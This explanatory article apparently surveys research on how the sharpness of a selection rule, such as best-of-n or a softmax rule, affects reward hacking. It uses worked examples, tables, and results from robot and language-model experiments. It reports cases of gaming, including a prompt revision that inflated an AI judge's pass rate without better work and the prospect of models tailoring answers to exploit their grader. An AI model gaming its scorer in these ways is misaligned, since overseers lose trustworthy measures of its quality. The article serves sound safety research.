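# How the sharpness of a selection rule changes the incentive to game the selector

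## What is a selection rule, and what does it mean to game one?

A selection rule is a procedure for choosing one of several candidates based on their scores. For example, a program might ask a language model the same question sixteen times and get sixteen different drafts, because the model picks its words partly at random. A second model scores each draft by predicting how much a person would like it. The program keeps the draft with the highest score and discards the rest.

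*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system of this kind at OpenAI. It searched the web, wrote 4, 16 or 64 answers to a question, and returned the one that scored highest with a reward model, which was trained on human comparisons to approximate human judgement. This procedure is called best-of-n. People preferred the largest version's best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. In September 2025, Anthropic used a variant to report coding results for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. It sampled several attempts at each problem, discarded those that broke visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82.0% on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified with these steps and 77.2% without them.

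Funding agencies, prize juries and forecasting tournaments similarly score people and choose among them. The selector is whoever scores the candidates and picks one, and the proposer is whoever or whatever produces a candidate. Scores have flaws, and a rule that always takes the top score may be very likely to pick candidates that benefit from them. One possible remedy is a softer rule, which favours high scores but leaves the choice partly to luck. Whether that reduces the exploitation of flaws depends on what the proposers are doing.

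### Score and quality

The score is what the selector measures, and quality is what the selector wants the score to track. In the drafting example, the score is the number the reward model assigns, and quality is whether the answer is correct and useful. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls these the proxy reward and the true reward. Selectors use the score because observing quality at the time of choosing is usually impossible or impractical.

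In reward hacking, the score goes up while quality stays flat or falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case from a working system in which an AI judge checked a model's explanations for its findings. A revision of the model's prompt, which introduced vocabulary the judge favoured, raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model's precision at identifying defects, its actual task, did not change.

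Some errors in a score don't affect which candidate is selected. If a reward model rates every draft three points too high, the drafts stay in the same order and the selector makes the same choice. Wahi makes this point with a formula in which score equals quality plus a constant. An error can change the choice only if it differs between candidates. For instance, a scorer that gives extra points for length can rank a padded wrong answer above a short right one.

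Gaming a selection rule means raising the chance of selection without raising quality. A grant applicant who fills a proposal with phrases that reviewers reward is gaming the score, while one who runs a better pilot study is not, though both may gain the same number of points. Gaming also includes misreporting, as when a forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely announces 95% in the hope of winning a tournament.

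### The family of rules

The most widely used soft rule is the softmax rule. It picks candidate $i$, whose score is $s_i$, with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\beta s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta s_j}}$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates. The number β is the sharpness of the rule. At β = 0 every candidate has the same chance and the scores play no part. As β grows the top score takes more and more of the probability, and in the limit it always wins. When the candidates are n outputs from a model, this is soft best-of-n, which *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced as a generalization of best-of-n.

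Suppose three drafts score 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1, their weights are e² ≈ 7.39, e ≈ 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the top draft is selected with probability 7.39/11.11, or 66.5%. The table compares this rule with four others.

| Rule | Draft scoring 2 | Draft scoring 1 | Draft scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the top (β = ∞) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, β = 2 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
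| Softmax, β = 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Uniform draw from the top two-thirds | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Top pick 70% of the time, uniform lottery 30% | 80% | 10% | 10% |

All four softer rules make the top draft less certain to win, but they distribute the remaining probability differently. The draw from the top two-thirds ignores the gap between the two drafts it admits and excludes the last one. The mixed rule gives the runner-up no more chance than the worst draft. Of the five rules, only softmax responds to the size of every gap. Under softmax, the odds between two candidates are $e^{\beta \times \text{gap}}$, whatever else is in the pool. Softmax with a finite β and the mixed rule both have full support, meaning that every candidate has some chance. "Softer" therefore covers several different changes, and what a proposer gains from an extra point depends on the rule.

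Every soft rule in the table makes the draft scoring 2 less likely to win. Because the rules use only scores, the reduction is the same whether that draft is padded or really is the best.

A value of β means nothing until one knows the scale of the scores. Multiply every score by ten, leave β alone, and the rule becomes ten times as sharp. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, deal with this by dividing each score by a measure of how much scores vary among candidates for the same decision, so that β counts in units of typical spread. WebGPT's scores had a natural unit instead. The difference between two of them was the logarithm of the odds that a human labeller would prefer one answer to the other. On that scale a one-point gap is a prediction that labellers will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a softmax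 rule with β = 1, given just those two answers, would choose it 73% of the time as well. With β = 2 it would choose it 88% of the time. (WebGPT itself always took the top.)

Papers on this topic don't use λ consistently. In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, λ is a temperature that divides the score, so β = 1/λ and a large λ means a soft rule. Khalaf and colleagues use λ for the inverse temperature, so their λ is β and a large λ means a sharp rule.

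The number of candidates is separate from the sharpness of the rule, and a selector can raise one while lowering the other. Going from sixteen drafts to sixty-four makes an extreme top score more likely, even if the rule for choosing among them stays the same.

### Who reacts to the rule

People use the phrase "incentive to game a score" for three different situations, and in one of them nobody has an incentive to do anything. A softer rule may affect each situation differently, so each needs its own question.

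Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its connection with the goal once people optimize for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classifies variants of the law by mechanism. An important distinction is whether anyone acts on the system or the selector only picks from existing options.

With **fixed candidates**, the sixteen drafts are written before the selector scores them, and its choice does not change how the model writes later drafts. Khattar and colleagues study a robot that works this way. A fixed control policy proposes up to 75 short movement sequences, a simulator with deliberate errors predicts the result of each, and the robot carries out the one with the best predicted result. Neither the model nor the control policy responds to the selection rule, so strictly speaking there is no gaming. Any harm comes from selection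 alone and requires no understanding of the scorer's weakness. Wahi calls this "selection-induced concentration", meaning that keeping the high scorers is enough to collect the errors. The question in this case is whether a softer rule picks a better candidate, on average, from the same pool.

Selection alone produces the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions of things worth about the same to every bidder, such as oil fields, where the most optimistic estimate tends to produce the highest bid and the winner tends to overpay. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reports that in the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled \$900 million and the second-highest bids \$370 million. It also reports that in classroom auctions of a jar worth \$8.00, the average winning bid was \$10.01. The jar is better evidence because the experimenter knew its true value. Smith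 and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the effect also occurs without bidding. Anyone who estimates the value of several options and takes the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is usually high partly by luck. Their example, reproduced in the EA Forum's entry on the subject, has three options all worth exactly zero and estimates with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With sixteen options, it would average about 1.77.

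Taking the top option can be the right choice even when its score is too high. In the illustration, all three options are worth the same, so the selector loses nothing by taking the top one, even though its estimate is wrong. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), which studies companies that test several versions of something and launch the winner, distinguishes how far the winner's estimate exceeds its true value from regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one available. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, where the score is quality plus random noise, a high-scoring option probably does have high quality, though less than its score indicates. The top option may not be the best choice when scores are noisier for some options than for others. For example, if a reward model's scores are much noisier for long drafts than for short ones, long drafts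 will rank first more often than they should, and a lower-ranked draft may be the better choice.

**In some cases, the model learns from what the selector picks**, because the selected output goes back into training. *BrowserAgent* (2025), a paper on web-browsing agents, describes a standard method called rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which the model generates several outputs for each input, an evaluation scores them, and the developers train the model on the best ones. Best-of-n doesn't belong in this category because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, it uses the reward model "as a reranker rather than as a training objective." A method's name doesn't reliably show whether it belongs. Nakano and colleagues called their procedure rejection sampling but used it with no further training. In separate runs, which do belong here, they trained the model by reinforcement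 learning against a reward model of the same kind.

Unlike in best-of-n, errors can accumulate during training. A padded answer that wins under best-of-n affects one user, but one that wins during training makes the model slightly more likely to pad, so the selector's next batch of candidates contains more padding. The model still needs no plan and no information about the rule. Wahi distinguishes this process, in which the scorer stays fixed, from a longer contest in which developers repair the scorer and the model then adapts to the repair. The question is whether softer selection slows the drift towards the scorer's flaws, and whether it slows real improvement just as much.

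**Strategic proposers**, such as applicants, contestants and forecasters, know the rule before they submit anything and choose what to submit accordingly. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this as the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. They connect it with Campbell's law, the social scientist's version, under which using a number for social decisions invites people to corrupt it. They also recount the possibly apocryphal story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras for the reward. "Incentive" has its ordinary meaning here, since the rule determines how much an extra point of score is worth, and the proposer weighs that against what it would take to get the point by honest work or by gaming. A selector who wants better work needs to know whether softening the rule discourages gaming more than it discourages effort. One who wants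 truthful forecasts needs to know whether some softer rule is incentive compatible, meaning that honest reporting becomes each forecaster's best strategy.

Like the applicants and forecasters, a model is a strategic proposer if it can work out how its grader scores answers and tailors its answers accordingly, even if its developers think of it as a fixed source of drafts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set this possibility aside because the models in its experiments were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies," but warned that its results might break down once models were powerful enough.

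## Does choosing less sharply reduce reward hacking when the candidates are fixed?

Choosing less sharply sometimes reduces reward hacking, depending on how the scorer errs. The selector has a fixed pool of drafts and a score for each. A softer rule moves probability from the top-scoring draft to lower-scoring ones, which improves the average pick only if the top-scoring drafts tend to be worse than the ones they beat. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* showed that quality under best-of-n can rise and then fall as n grows. Later work has examined when this happens and what a selector can do about it.

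### What the two procedures do

Best-of-n and soft best-of-n both draw n outputs independently from the same model and score each one. They differ only in the last step, where best-of-n returns the highest-scoring output and soft best-of-n picks by the softmax rule. At β = 0, soft best-of-n gives the same result on average as drawing a single output from the model.

Both procedures make high-scoring outputs more common than they are in the base model. The usual measure of how much selection has changed the mix is the KL divergence. If the base model writes output $x$ with probability $P(x)$ and the whole procedure returns it with probability $Q(x)$, then

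$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_x Q(x) \log \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

The ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$ is how many times more common selection has made that output. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio over the outputs that the procedure returns, and it is zero if selection changes nothing. For best-of-n it obeys

$$D \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

with natural logarithms. The bound is 1.84 for sixteen drafts and 3.17 for sixty-four, so it grows slowly. Earlier papers treated the formula as the exact value, but *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* points to later proofs that it is only an upper bound. When many drafts tie for the top score, the true divergence can be far smaller.

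*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound for soft best-of-n that depends on both n and β. With scores rescaled to between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most $\log \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)e^{-\beta}}$. For sixteen drafts, the bound is 2.21 at β = 3 and 0.90 at β = 1. As β grows, the bound approaches log 16, or 2.77, which is looser than the bound for best-of-n above.

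### Two scorers with opposite flaws

Suppose a draft's score is the sum of its quality and the scorer's error, which are independent and each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A draft that scores 3 might have quality 3 and no error, or quality 0 and an error of 3, but the average quality of drafts with that score is 1.5, because quality and error have the same distribution. A draft's expected quality is always half its score, so the expected quality of the selected draft is half its expected score, however sharply the rule selects.

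In this case the selector should always take the highest-scoring draft. With sixteen drafts, the highest score averages 2.50 and the winner's quality averages 1.25. With β = 1, the average score stays below 2 however many drafts there are, so average quality stays below 1. Choosing at random gives an average quality of 0. Although taking the top draft produces a severe winner's curse, with the score overstating quality by 1.25 points on average, choosing less sharply would only lower the average quality. With sixty-four drafts, the winner's average quality rises to 1.66. If the scorer were noisier, expected quality would be a smaller fraction of the score, but it would still rise with the score.

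Now suppose instead that 1% of drafts contain an exploit. These drafts are worthless and score 1, while all other drafts are equally good and score 0. With sixteen drafts, the chance that at least one contains the exploit is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or 14.9%, and whenever one does, the hard rule picks it. The softmax rule picks an exploit 8.7% of the time at β = 3 and 2.4% of the time at β = 1. Here softening is all gain, because the scorer has no useful information to lose. (These figures are for a single round. If the winner went back into training, the 1% would itself grow.)

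For a rule that looks only at scores, whether choosing less sharply helps depends on how the average quality of drafts changes with their score. If average quality keeps rising all the way up, the top-scoring draft is the best choice, however large the scoring errors are. If it falls near the top, a softer rule can help. The selector can't tell which is true from the scores alone.

KL divergence doesn't reveal it either. Best-of-sixteen moves the output distribution by the full 1.84 in the first example, where it only helps. In the second, most drafts tie, so it moves the distribution by only 0.27, yet it makes the user almost fifteen times as likely to get a worthless answer. Wahi makes the general point that a small shift can land on an exploit already close to the model's normal behaviour, while a large shift may lead to outputs that the scorer rates accurately.

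### Limits on how much a rule can amplify a rare output

Even without knowing where the errors are, a selector can limit how much more common its rule makes outputs that exploit them. Best-of-n can return an output only if the model draws it at least once in n tries, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance of drawing it in one try. Choosing from sixteen drafts can therefore make an exploit at most sixteen times as common.

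A quantilizer limits average harm, and the limit doesn't depend on the number of drafts. It ranks the base model's outputs by score and draws uniformly from the top fraction q, so outputs in that fraction become 1/q times as likely and the rest are never chosen. If no output does negative harm, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore causes at most ten times the base model's average harm, even if the scorer is wrong in the worst possible places. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the idea, which came from its researcher Jessica Taylor. Its motivating example is a program that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

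When scores lie between 0 and 1, the softmax rule also cannot make any output more than n/(1 + (n−1)e^(−β)) times as common. This is the quantity inside the logarithm in the bound from Aminian and colleagues. It never exceeds e^β, so at β = 1 an exploit can become at most about 2.7 times as common, however many drafts the selector draws.

The table applies these rules to the 1% exploit.

| Rule | 16 drafts | 64 drafts | Unlimited drafts |
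|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the top | 14.9% | 47.4% | 100% |
| Softmax, β = 3 | 8.7% | 13.8% | 16.9% |
| Uniform draw from the top quarter | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Uniform lottery | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The number of candidates therefore matters as much as the softness of the rule. Under the hard rule, going from sixteen drafts to sixty-four more than triples the chance of picking the exploit, while at β = 1 the chance barely changes. A selector can keep the hard rule and draw fewer drafts instead of softening it. With four drafts, the hard rule picks the exploit 3.9% of the time, about as often as a draw from the top quarter of sixteen.

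That protection lowers average quality. In the example with normal errors, picking at random from the top quarter of sixteen drafts gives an average quality of 0.85, about a third less than the 1.25 from taking the top draft. Taking the top draft of four gives only 0.73. So at roughly the same exposure to the exploit, generating many drafts and choosing softly does somewhat better than generating few and choosing sharply, but it takes four times as much computation.

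The limits also work only for exploits that are rare to begin with. If the model pads 30% of its drafts, a rule that can make padding up to four times as common gives no protection, because four times 30% is more than 100%.

### Finding the point where quality turns

Khalaf and colleagues study the in-between case, where the score is informative up to a point and misleading beyond it. In their toy example, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a draft with score $x$ has quality proportional to $x^{12}(1-x)$. Quality climbs steeply with the score, peaks at a score of about 0.92, and falls to zero at a score of 1. If the best possible quality is 1, their formula gives an average quality that rises from 0.19 for a single draft to 0.68 for the highest-scoring of twelve or thirteen, then falls to 0.32 for the highest-scoring of eighty.

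Their main theorem concerns what happens as a selector turns up a single setting, such as n. It says that average quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. The theorem has two conditions on the selection procedure:

- For any two scores, turning up the setting must raise the odds of returning the higher-scoring output over the lower-scoring one.
- The proportional change in an output's probability must vary continuously with its score, and must be greater for higher scores.

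Best-of-n meets both conditions, so four patterns are possible: steady improvement (as in the normal-error example), a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline (as in the 1% exploit). The paper calls reward hacking "inevitable", but the theorem allows for cases where it never happens.

The theorem is also too broad as stated, because it allows any bounded measure of quality. Suppose a draft's quality is 1 if its score falls between the 70th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. Best-of-n then averages 0.43 at n = 5, 0.05 at n = 45 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so average quality changes direction twice as n grows. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, which seems a reasonable assumption for many scorers. Without that assumption, a selector who sees average quality falling as n grows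 can't be sure it will keep falling.

According to the appendix, the theorem's guarantee does not hold for soft best-of-n, and numerical methods become unstable there. When n is fixed and β is adjusted, the probability of returning an output depends on which other drafts are in the pool, and averaging over all possible pools gives no simple formula to check against the theorem's conditions. So the theorem describes the danger of taking the top-scoring draft from a growing pool, but it doesn't establish that there is a single best β.

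The same paper presents HedgeTune, an algorithm for finding a good sharpness setting. It needs a sample of outputs with both their scores and their true quality, which in practice means running a better judge on the sample once, such as a stronger reward model that takes too much compute to use every time. HedgeTune converts the scores to percentiles and looks for the setting at which further sharpening stops improving true quality. For soft best-of-n, this is the β at which score no longer correlates with quality among the candidates, when each candidate is weighted by how likely the rule is to pick it. HedgeTune doesn't need access to the model's probabilities.

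To test the approach, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and then corrupted the scores at the top of the range, so that better summaries there scored lower. Even when the corruption affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned β did about 10% better than best-of-n once there were around fifty candidates, measured by how often the chosen summary beat a random one by at least 10%. However, the test favored soft best-of-n because the researchers put the flaw where softening would help.

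In their second, more natural experiment, they trained small reward models on comparisons made by a larger one, whose scores they treated as true quality. Some runs had 25% noise in the labels. In runs where quality rose and then fell, a well-chosen β reached the peak without the later decline, as did a well-chosen n with the hard rule. When a small reward model disagreed with the large one throughout, the best β was zero, so the selector should have ignored the scores. A good β often exists, but finding it requires some independent check on quality, and the ordinary search they used to find these settings also required one.

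The paper also introduces Best-of-Poisson, which softens selection while still returning the top scorer. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates one more output than that number, and returns the one with the highest score. Because the pool is sometimes small, lower-scoring outputs win more often than they would in a pool of fixed size. When scores are spread evenly, the result is almost identical to that of the softmax rule with unlimited outputs. At the same average score, the two differ in KL divergence from the base model by at most 0.007. Best-of-Poisson can multiply any output's probability by at most 1 + μ, which is also the average number of outputs it generates.

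The limiting softmax distribution has the highest average score of any distribution with the same KL divergence from the base model. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that soft best-of-n approaches it at a rate proportional to 1/n. With scores between 0 and 1, soft best-of-n with sixteen drafts is within 0.02 of the limit at β = 1 and within 0.28 at β = 3. However, the limit is optimal only with respect to the score, so an optimal selector with a bad scorer can still choose bad answers.

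### When theory favours the hard rule

Aminian and colleagues look for guarantees about quality instead. They bound the regret, which is how far the expected quality of the pick falls short of the best available, and they measure the scorer's error by

$$\varepsilon_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta (r^\star - \hat r)^2}\right]$$

where $r^\star$ is true quality, $\hat r$ is the score, and the average runs over the base model's outputs. When β is close to zero this is the ordinary mean squared error. As β grows, large errors count for more and more, and in the limit only the single largest error counts. So the guarantee for the hard rule depends on the scorer's worst mistake anywhere, while the guarantee for a soft rule depends on something closer to its typical mistake. In exchange, the soft rule's bound has an extra term that shrinks as β grows, to account for the good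 outputs it passes over.

With a perfect scorer, the two bounds differ only by the extra term, and the hard rule has the better bound. With a flawed scorer, some intermediate β can have the better bound if the gap between typical and worst errors is large enough. However, the rule with the better guarantee may not perform better in practice. The guarantees are also weak. If the base model writes a top-quality answer one time in a hundred, and a top-scoring answer equally rarely, the error term for the hard rule is twenty times the scorer's largest error. Since quality runs from 0 to 1, the bound is uninformative unless that largest error is below 0.05.

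Their experiment is more informative. They had a small language model answer prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, drew up to 256 answers to each, and used another language model to judge how harmless the selected answer was. With a weak reward model, best-of-n got worse as the number of answers grew, and soft selection reduced the decline. But all the scores with the weak reward model fell between about 0.48 and 0.52 on a normalized scale, while with a strong reward model they rose from about 0.5 to about 0.85. Soft selection therefore recovered only about 0.01 or 0.02, far less than the improvement from using a better reward model.

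Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that best-of-n is often close to the best possible method. They measure success by win rate, the chance that a judge with perfect knowledge of quality would prefer the selected output to a random one from the base model. They measure the scorer's error by how often it disagrees with that judge about which of two random outputs is better. If the scorer and the judge disagree on 1% of pairs, the scorer's estimate of the win rate when choosing from sixteen outputs can be off by at most sixteen percentage points, because best-of-n then makes no output more than sixteen times as common as it is in the base model.

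Their bound on best-of-n has two parts. One grows with n because a larger pool contains more of the scorer's mistakes, and the other shrinks because a larger pool is more likely to contain an excellent output. When n is chosen to balance the two, best-of-n matches a lower bound for every method that draws samples and scores them, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. Under this measure, a soft rule can improve only slightly on best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

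This argument depends heavily on measuring success by win rate. Audrey Huang and colleagues had earlier found best-of-n suboptimal when success is measured by expected quality. Under win rate, a disastrous answer counts as one loss, the same as a slightly dull one. Win rate therefore suits a chatbot whose developers compare answers in pairs, but it is a poor measure for a program that might delete someone's files. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a small disagreement rate on pairs doesn't guarantee a small loss of expected quality.

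They also show that best-of-n still deteriorates if n grows too large. Their remedy is in effect a quantilizer, which draws N outputs, keeps the best N/M of them, and returns one of those at random. M sets how selective the rule is, and the bound on regret no longer worsens as N increases. The selector still has to choose M, and they expect best-of-n to remain the standard method where this stability isn't needed. The remedy seems a clear improvement for someone who wants to add computation without retuning n each time.

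### Correcting the score instead

Softening treats all high scores as equally suspect, while a rival approach tries to identify which ones are unreliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) keeps the hard rule but subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to how unusual the answer is for the reward model. The paper calls this caution. It is a form of pessimism, which means ranking options by a conservative estimate of their value.

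To measure how unusual an answer is, they train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network predicts this representation accurately for answers like those in its training data but poorly for strange ones, so they use its prediction error as the penalty. Training needs only prompts and the model's own answers, not labels of which answers are correct.

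They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three sets of reasoning problems, drawing up to 512 answers per problem. The penalty network was trained only on the training problems from GSM8K, a collection of school math problems. The table gives the accuracy of the selected answers, first at the best number of candidates and then at 512.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
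|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and also raised the peak, which is better than a softer rule can usually do. In the other two rows, selection worked best when it ignored the reward model and chose the most typical-looking answer. So part of the benefit came from relying less on a reward model that was making selection worse, and a very soft rule would also have avoided some of that harm.

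Pessimism works if exploits are unusual. If an exploit is common in the model's ordinary answers, as padding may be, the penalty network would treat it as typical and not penalize it, but the network might penalize an unusually good answer for being unfamiliar. Yu and colleagues prove that their method improves on best-of-n, but only in a simplified linear setting whose assumptions rule out much of this problem.

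### A test with a simulated robot

The most direct test of softening is the robot study by Khattar and colleagues, published in November 2026. They put three kinds of error into the simulator that scores the robot's candidate movements. One shifted the predicted positions of objects by random amounts, typically 10 centimetres in each direction. The other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. The real outcome came from an accurate copy of the simulator, so every difference in results is due to selection.

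The experiment covered 60 tasks, each run ten times. Without selection, the robot completed the task safely in 43.8% of runs and broke a safety constraint in 10.3%. Taking the top of 75 candidates with an accurate simulator raised safe completion to 49.8% and cut violations to 4.5%. With the three flawed simulators, the same rule averaged 47.0% safe completion and 9.1% violations. The hard rule with a flawed score was therefore still better on average than no selection, but it lost most of the safety gain achieved with the accurate simulator.

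They then kept the 75 candidates and tried soft selection with β at 0.5, 2, 8 and 16. The table compares the hard rule with the best β for each kind of error.

| Error in the simulator | Safe completion, hard rule | Safe completion, soft rule | Violations, hard rule | Violations, soft rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly (β = 16) | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly (β = 8) | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
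| Noisy object positions (β = 2) | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

With noisy positions, β = 16 gave 45.5% safe completion and 8.5% violations, almost the same as at β = 2. Under the two arm errors, most of the gains from selection disappeared at β = 0.5. No single β was best on both measures for every error, and Khattar and colleagues conclude that soft selection "offers a modest mitigation".

Even that may be slightly generous. Each safe-completion percentage has a 90% margin of error of just over three points, and the table shows only the best of four settings, which makes the soft rule look better. Soft selection with the weak-arm simulator even beat the hard rule with an accurate one, 53.0% to 49.8%. That could be chance, or the score could be flawed even when the simulator is accurate, because the score covers only the next five control steps and the robot has to finish the whole task.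 Still, the soft rule did better on both measures under all three simulator errors.

The successful settings were also fairly sharp. This study scales β to the typical spread of scores within a pool. At β = 16, a candidate whose score is one typical spread above another's is almost nine million times as likely to win, and at β = 8 about three thousand times. Such a rule randomizes only among candidates whose scores are nearly tied. The gains under the two arm errors therefore came from giving little weight to tiny differences among the top scores, while large differences still determined what the robot chose.

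Khattar and colleagues also tried changing how the score combines safety with progress on the task. They adapted a method from *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) that combines several reward models and calibrates the weight of each. New weights raised safe completions from 34 to 43 out of 50 on one group of tasks near simulated human hands, with the arm responding too strongly. But across all the tasks held back for testing, the same approach made little difference when the arm responded too strongly, and it lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% when the arm responded too weakly.

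Some of the robot's failures would remain under either fix. The researchers counted decisions in which the robot chose a movement that the simulator predicted to be safe but that broke a constraint. With noisy positions, even a rule that rejected every movement predicted to be unsafe made 95 such choices from pools of five and 161 from pools of seventy-five. A softer rule can pick these movements less often by picking high scorers less often in general, but it can't distinguish them from movements that really are safe, because it has only the simulator's predictions.

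## What happens when the proposing model is trained on what gets selected?

When developers train a model on what a rule selects, a slight preference for an exploit can grow each round until most drafts contain the exploit. A softer rule slows this growth, but it also slows real improvement. Developers can stop the growth by keeping the model close to its starting point or by ending the training in time.

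### From selecting outputs to changing the model

The basic procedure is rejection sampling fine-tuning, repeated with the new model each round. Successful versions have drawn 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The same loop can arise without anyone planning it. The image generator Midjourney offers four images for each request, and users pick one to enlarge. A public dataset called JourneyDB collected the enlarged images, so a later model may train on what users of an earlier one selected. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives this example. It treats the user's choice as a softmax rule and assumes that the next model reproduces the selected outputs exactly.

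Suppose the selector draws n outputs from the current model $p_t$, where n is large. About $n\,p_t(x)$ of them are output $x$, each with weight $e^{\beta s(x)}$, and the weights of the whole pool add up to about n times their average. The n cancels, and the next model writes $x$ with probability

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{\beta s(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_t}\left[e^{\beta s(y)}\right]}$$

Each round multiplies an output's probability by $e^{\beta s(x)}$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After t rounds the multiplier is $e^{t\beta s(x)}$, so t rounds at sharpness β give the same result as one round at sharpness tβ.

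In the earlier example, 1% of the model's drafts contain an exploit, which scores 1, and every other draft scores 0. The odds of drawing an exploit start at 1 to 99, and each round multiplies them by $e^\beta$. Exploits make up half of all outputs once tβ reaches ln 99, or about 4.6. That takes about 4.6 rounds at β = 1 and 18.4 at β = 0.25.

| Rule in each round | Start | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
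|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of 16 drafts | 1% | 14.9% | 92.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Uniform draw from the top quarter | 1% | 4% | 16% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60.0% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Softmax, β = 0.25 | 1% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 3.4% | 11.0% | 60.0% |

All rows except the first assume a very large pool. Smaller pools slow the drift under softmax. At β = 1, a rare output that scores one point above the rest becomes at most 1.9 times as common each round with four candidates, as on Midjourney, compared with 2.7 times in a very large pool.

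The first row follows from an identity that *BOND* (2024) uses. If a model's outputs already follow the best-of-n distribution of the original model, taking the best of n of them gives the same distribution as taking the best of n² from the original. After M rounds, the result is the best of $n^M$. Two rounds of best-of-16 are therefore as sharp as choosing from 256 original drafts, and even best-of-2 matches one round of best-of-16 after four rounds.

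The guarantees from one-shot selection also weaken over repeated rounds. Drawing from the top quarter can make an output at most four times as common in one round, but up to sixteen times in two rounds and sixty-four in three. Giving every draft some chance of selection doesn't help either. If the selector takes the top of sixteen drafts 70% of the time and picks one uniformly at random the other 30%, an exploit that starts at 1% of outputs still rises to 10.7% after one round and 61.8% after two. The random picks come from the current model, which has already drifted toward the exploit.

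### Softness changes the speed and leaves the path alone

Because only the product tβ matters, a model trained with β = 0.25 passes through the same distributions as one trained with β = 1, but takes four times as many rounds. Any good effects of selection also take four times as long to appear. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, with any number of candidates above one, the model ends up producing only the highest-scoring outputs, in the same relative proportions as the starting model.

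Wahi works through an example with five possible outputs, in which the scorer overrates two that are poor and rare. Average quality starts at 0.31, peaks at about 0.67 when the total sharpness tβ is about 6, and falls to 0.40 when tβ reaches 20. The peak is equally high whether it takes six rounds at β = 1 or twenty-four at β = 0.25.

A softer rule spreads the exploit more slowly, which gives a developer who checks quality between rounds more chances to notice the problem. With the hard rule, the exploit jumps from 14.9% to 92.4% between two consecutive checks, whereas at β = 0.25 no single round adds more than about six percentage points.

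### What stops the drift

The standard remedy is a penalty for leaving the starting model. Developers train the model $\pi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[s(x)] - w\,D(\pi \,\|\, p_0)$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence from the starting model $p_0$ and $w$ is the weight of the penalty. The best possible $\pi$ under this objective is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{s(x)/w}$. This is exactly what one softmax round with β = 1/w produces from a large pool. However, in this case more training doesn't push the model any further, because beyond this point the penalty grows faster than the score.

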